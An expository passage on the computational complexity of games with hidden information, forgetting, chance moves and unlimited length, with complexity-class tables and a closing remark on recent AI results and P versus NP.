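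### The classification by Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor

Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995), in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, studied how the players' information and memory affect which problems a game can express. In their model, player 1 argues that the answer to a question is yes, and player 2 argues that it is no. They send their moves to a referee, a computer that runs in polynomial time and may use random numbers. The referee decides what to tell each player about the other's moves, then names the winner after polynomially many moves. The players may use mixed strategies.

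In the exact version of the model, the answer is yes if player 1 can guarantee at least a 1/2 probability of winning, and no otherwise. In the approximate version, this probability must be at least 2/3 when the answer is yes and at most 1/3 when it is no. The table gives the class of problems that each kind of game can express, according to Feigenbaum.

| Players | Exact version | Approximate version |
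|---|---|---|
| both have perfect information | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| both have hidden information and perfect recall | EXPTIME | EXPTIME, or PSPACE with a single round |
| only player 1 forgets | NEXP | NEXP |
| only player 2 forgets | coNEXP | coNEXP |

The class coNEXP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proof of a "no" answer in exponential time, as NEXP does for "yes" answers. Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian proved the approximate results for perfect recall in 1997.

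Open games and hidden-information games with perfect recall can both be solved in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, but they fall into different complexity classes when the input is the rules instead of the tree.

The tiling problem shows how forgetting raises the complexity to NEXP. Player 1 claims that a tiling exists. The referee picks a random cell and asks which tile lies there, then asks about the same cell or a neighbouring one. Player 1 must name the same tile for the same cell, matching tiles for neighbours, and tiles that fit the rules for the border and the corner. If player 1 remembers the first question, they can choose the second tile to fit the first, but if they have forgotten it, they can be sure of winning only by answering from a correct tiling of the whole grid. If the referee also declares player 1 the loser in half of all games regardless of the answers,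 player 1 can win with probability 1/2 if a tiling exists and only with a lower probability if none does, as the exact version requires.

Some of the difficulty comes from requiring an exact value. *On the complexity of succinct zero-sum games* considers games in which both players choose at the same time from exponentially many options and a short program computes the payoff. Finding the exact value is EXPTIME-hard. Finding it to within a fixed error is complete for promise-S₂ᵖ, a much easier class within PSPACE.

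### Pure strategies when only the rules are given

Li and colleagues asked the same question for a player who is not allowed to randomise. The table compares their results for games given as trees and games given by their rules. Every player has perfect recall except the opponent in the last row, which is a team whose members cannot share what they know.

| Game | Tree written out | Only the rules given |
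|---|---|---|
| no chance moves, open or hidden information | linear time | PSPACE-complete |
| chance moves, open information | linear time | PSPACE-complete |
| chance moves, hidden information | NP-complete | NEXP-complete |
| chance moves, opponent is a team | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NEXP^NP-complete |

NEXP^NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time with the help of an instant solver for NP problems. The first row shows that hidden information alone does not put a game outside PSPACE. Without chance moves, backward induction still finds the best pure strategy, and a computer can check the positions in each information set one by one.

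With chance moves, the problem can be NEXP-hard even for a player who sees everything. In the proof by Li and colleagues, chance picks a cell of a $2^n$ by $2^n$ grid, and player 1 sees it and lays a tile there. Player 2, who sees neither the cell nor the tile, names two neighbouring cells and a tile for each, such that the two tiles do not fit together. Player 1 gets 0 if the tile laid breaks the border or corner rules, 1/2 if player 2 named the chosen cell with the tile laid there, and 1 otherwise.

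A pure strategy for player 1 is a covering of the grid. If the covering is correct, at most one of player 2's two tiles can be right, so player 1 loses 1/2 in at most one of the $4^n$ cells and guarantees at least $1-\tfrac12\cdot4^{-n}$. If no correct covering exists, either player 2 can name two clashing tiles in player 1's covering, and player 1 loses 1/2 in two cells, or the covering breaks a border or corner rule, and player 1 loses 1 in at least one cell. Player 1 can then guarantee at most $1-4^{-n}$. Deciding which guarantee player 1 can reach therefore solves the tiling problem.

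### A hidden deal is enough

In poker, the betting is public and only the cards are hidden. In 2024, Li, Zanuttini and Ventos studied whether such games are easier to solve than those in which players can also hide their moves, in *Combinatorial Games with Incomplete Information*. In their model, chance makes one deal at the start, each player sees part of it, and every later move is public, as in the card play of bridge.

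For games in which every move is public, cost has been measured against the written-out tree of public moves and the list of possible deals, not against the rules. By that measure, these games are in the same complexity class as general games for every combination of information studied, so the difficulty does not depend on hidden moves.

One construction shows how partners can keep a plan secret while moving in public. Each of two partners receives a random bit that nobody else sees, then announces a bit. Combining an announcement with the announcer's secret bit gives that partner's answer, and the partners win if their answers match. They can agree on an answer beforehand, and each announces it unchanged if their secret bit is 0 and reversed if it is 1. The announcements look random to everyone else, like a message encrypted with a one-time pad. The second partner cannot decode the first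 one's announcement either, and so has to rely on the plan. This reproduces the partners' task in the game of matching bits.

### Games without a limit on their length

Generalised chess has no limit on the number of moves. On an $n$ by $n$ board, each square is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, so there are at most about $13^{n^2}$ arrangements. A game can last exponentially many moves, so even a single line of play may not fit in polynomial memory.

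*Decision Algorithms for Multiplayer Games of Incomplete Information* (Reif and Peterson, 1981) describes a method that works for open games in general. A computer lists all the positions and marks those where player 1 has already won. It then repeatedly marks every position from which player 1 can move to a marked one, and every position from which player 2 can only move to a marked one. When no new marks appear, the marked positions are exactly those from which player 1 can force a win. This takes exponential time, and Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that generalised chess is EXPTIME-complete.

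With hidden information, a player has to keep track of all the positions that fit what they have seen. If there are $N$ positions, there are up to $2^N$ such sets. Since $N$ is already exponential, the marking method takes doubly exponential time. Reif proved in *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information* (1984) that solving some of these games is complete for doubly exponential time. In "blindfold" games, where the opponent's moves never change anything the player can see, the problem is complete for exponential space. A plan in a blindfold game is just a list of moves, and a computer can follow it by storing one set of positions at a time.

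These results concern whether a player can force a win, not the best average payoff, which is even harder to find in games without a time limit. Li and colleagues cite a 2003 proof by Madani and colleagues that, without a time limit, planning is undecidable for a single decision-maker who sees only part of the situation and faces only chance. This means that no algorithm can solve every case correctly.

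Even the question of whether a team can force a win can be undecidable. Gary Peterson and John Reif proved this in 1979 for games with three players and a fixed amount of memory for the position. In their proof, two partners separately recite the steps of an arbitrary computer program. The opponent can check one partner's recital against the other's, at the same step or one step later, without telling them which. The partners can then win only by reciting the program's true run to its end, so deciding whether they can win means deciding whether the program ever stops. Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can decide that for all programs.

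The problem becomes decidable if we can rank the partners so that each sees everything the next one sees. Reif and Peterson's algorithm then takes time given by a tower of $k+1$ exponentials. Here $k$ is the number of groups of partners with the same information, not counting a group that sees everything the opponent sees. An open game has $k=0$, and a single player with hidden information has $k=1$. *Lower bounds for multiplayer noncooperative games of incomplete information* proves that no algorithm can avoid this growth in the worst case.

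The table combines these results with those of *Constraint Logic*, which adapts one simple game on a network to many of these settings.

| Game | Polynomially many moves | No limit on moves |
|---|---|---|
| one-player puzzle, nothing hidden | NP | PSPACE |
| two players, open information | PSPACE | EXPTIME |
| two players, hidden information, forcing a win | PSPACE | doubly exponential time |
| two players, hidden information, best average payoff | EXPTIME | undecidable |
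| team whose members know different things | NEXP | undecidable |

### Which differences have proofs

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that computers can solve more problems when they have sufficiently more time. It follows that some problems in EXPTIME have no polynomial-time method, including solving generalised chess and finding the exact value of every game of polynomial length with hidden information and perfect recall. It also follows that some problems need doubly exponential time. In games of unlimited length, hidden information makes it strictly harder to decide whether a player can force a win.

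Nobody has proved that hidden information makes games of polynomial length harder to solve, because nobody has proved that PSPACE differs from EXPTIME. Nor has anyone proved that open games of polynomial length lack a polynomial-time method, since PSPACE might equal P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. PSPACE must differ from at least one of P and EXPTIME, because those two differ from each other, and most researchers expect it to differ from both.

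Whether forgetting increases the time needed to solve a game depends partly on whether NEXP differs from EXPTIME, which is also unproved. A proof that they differ would also prove that P differs from NP. To see why, suppose that P equals NP, and lengthen the input of any problem in NEXP with exponentially many blank symbols. Checking a solution now takes polynomial time in the length of the new input, so the lengthened problem is in NP and can be solved in polynomial time. That time is exponential in the length of the original input, so NEXP would equal EXPTIME.

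In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems, several of them in theoretical computer science. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, notes that none of them brings us closer to resolving P versus NP. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 2026) advises readers not to expect AI to settle the question soon.
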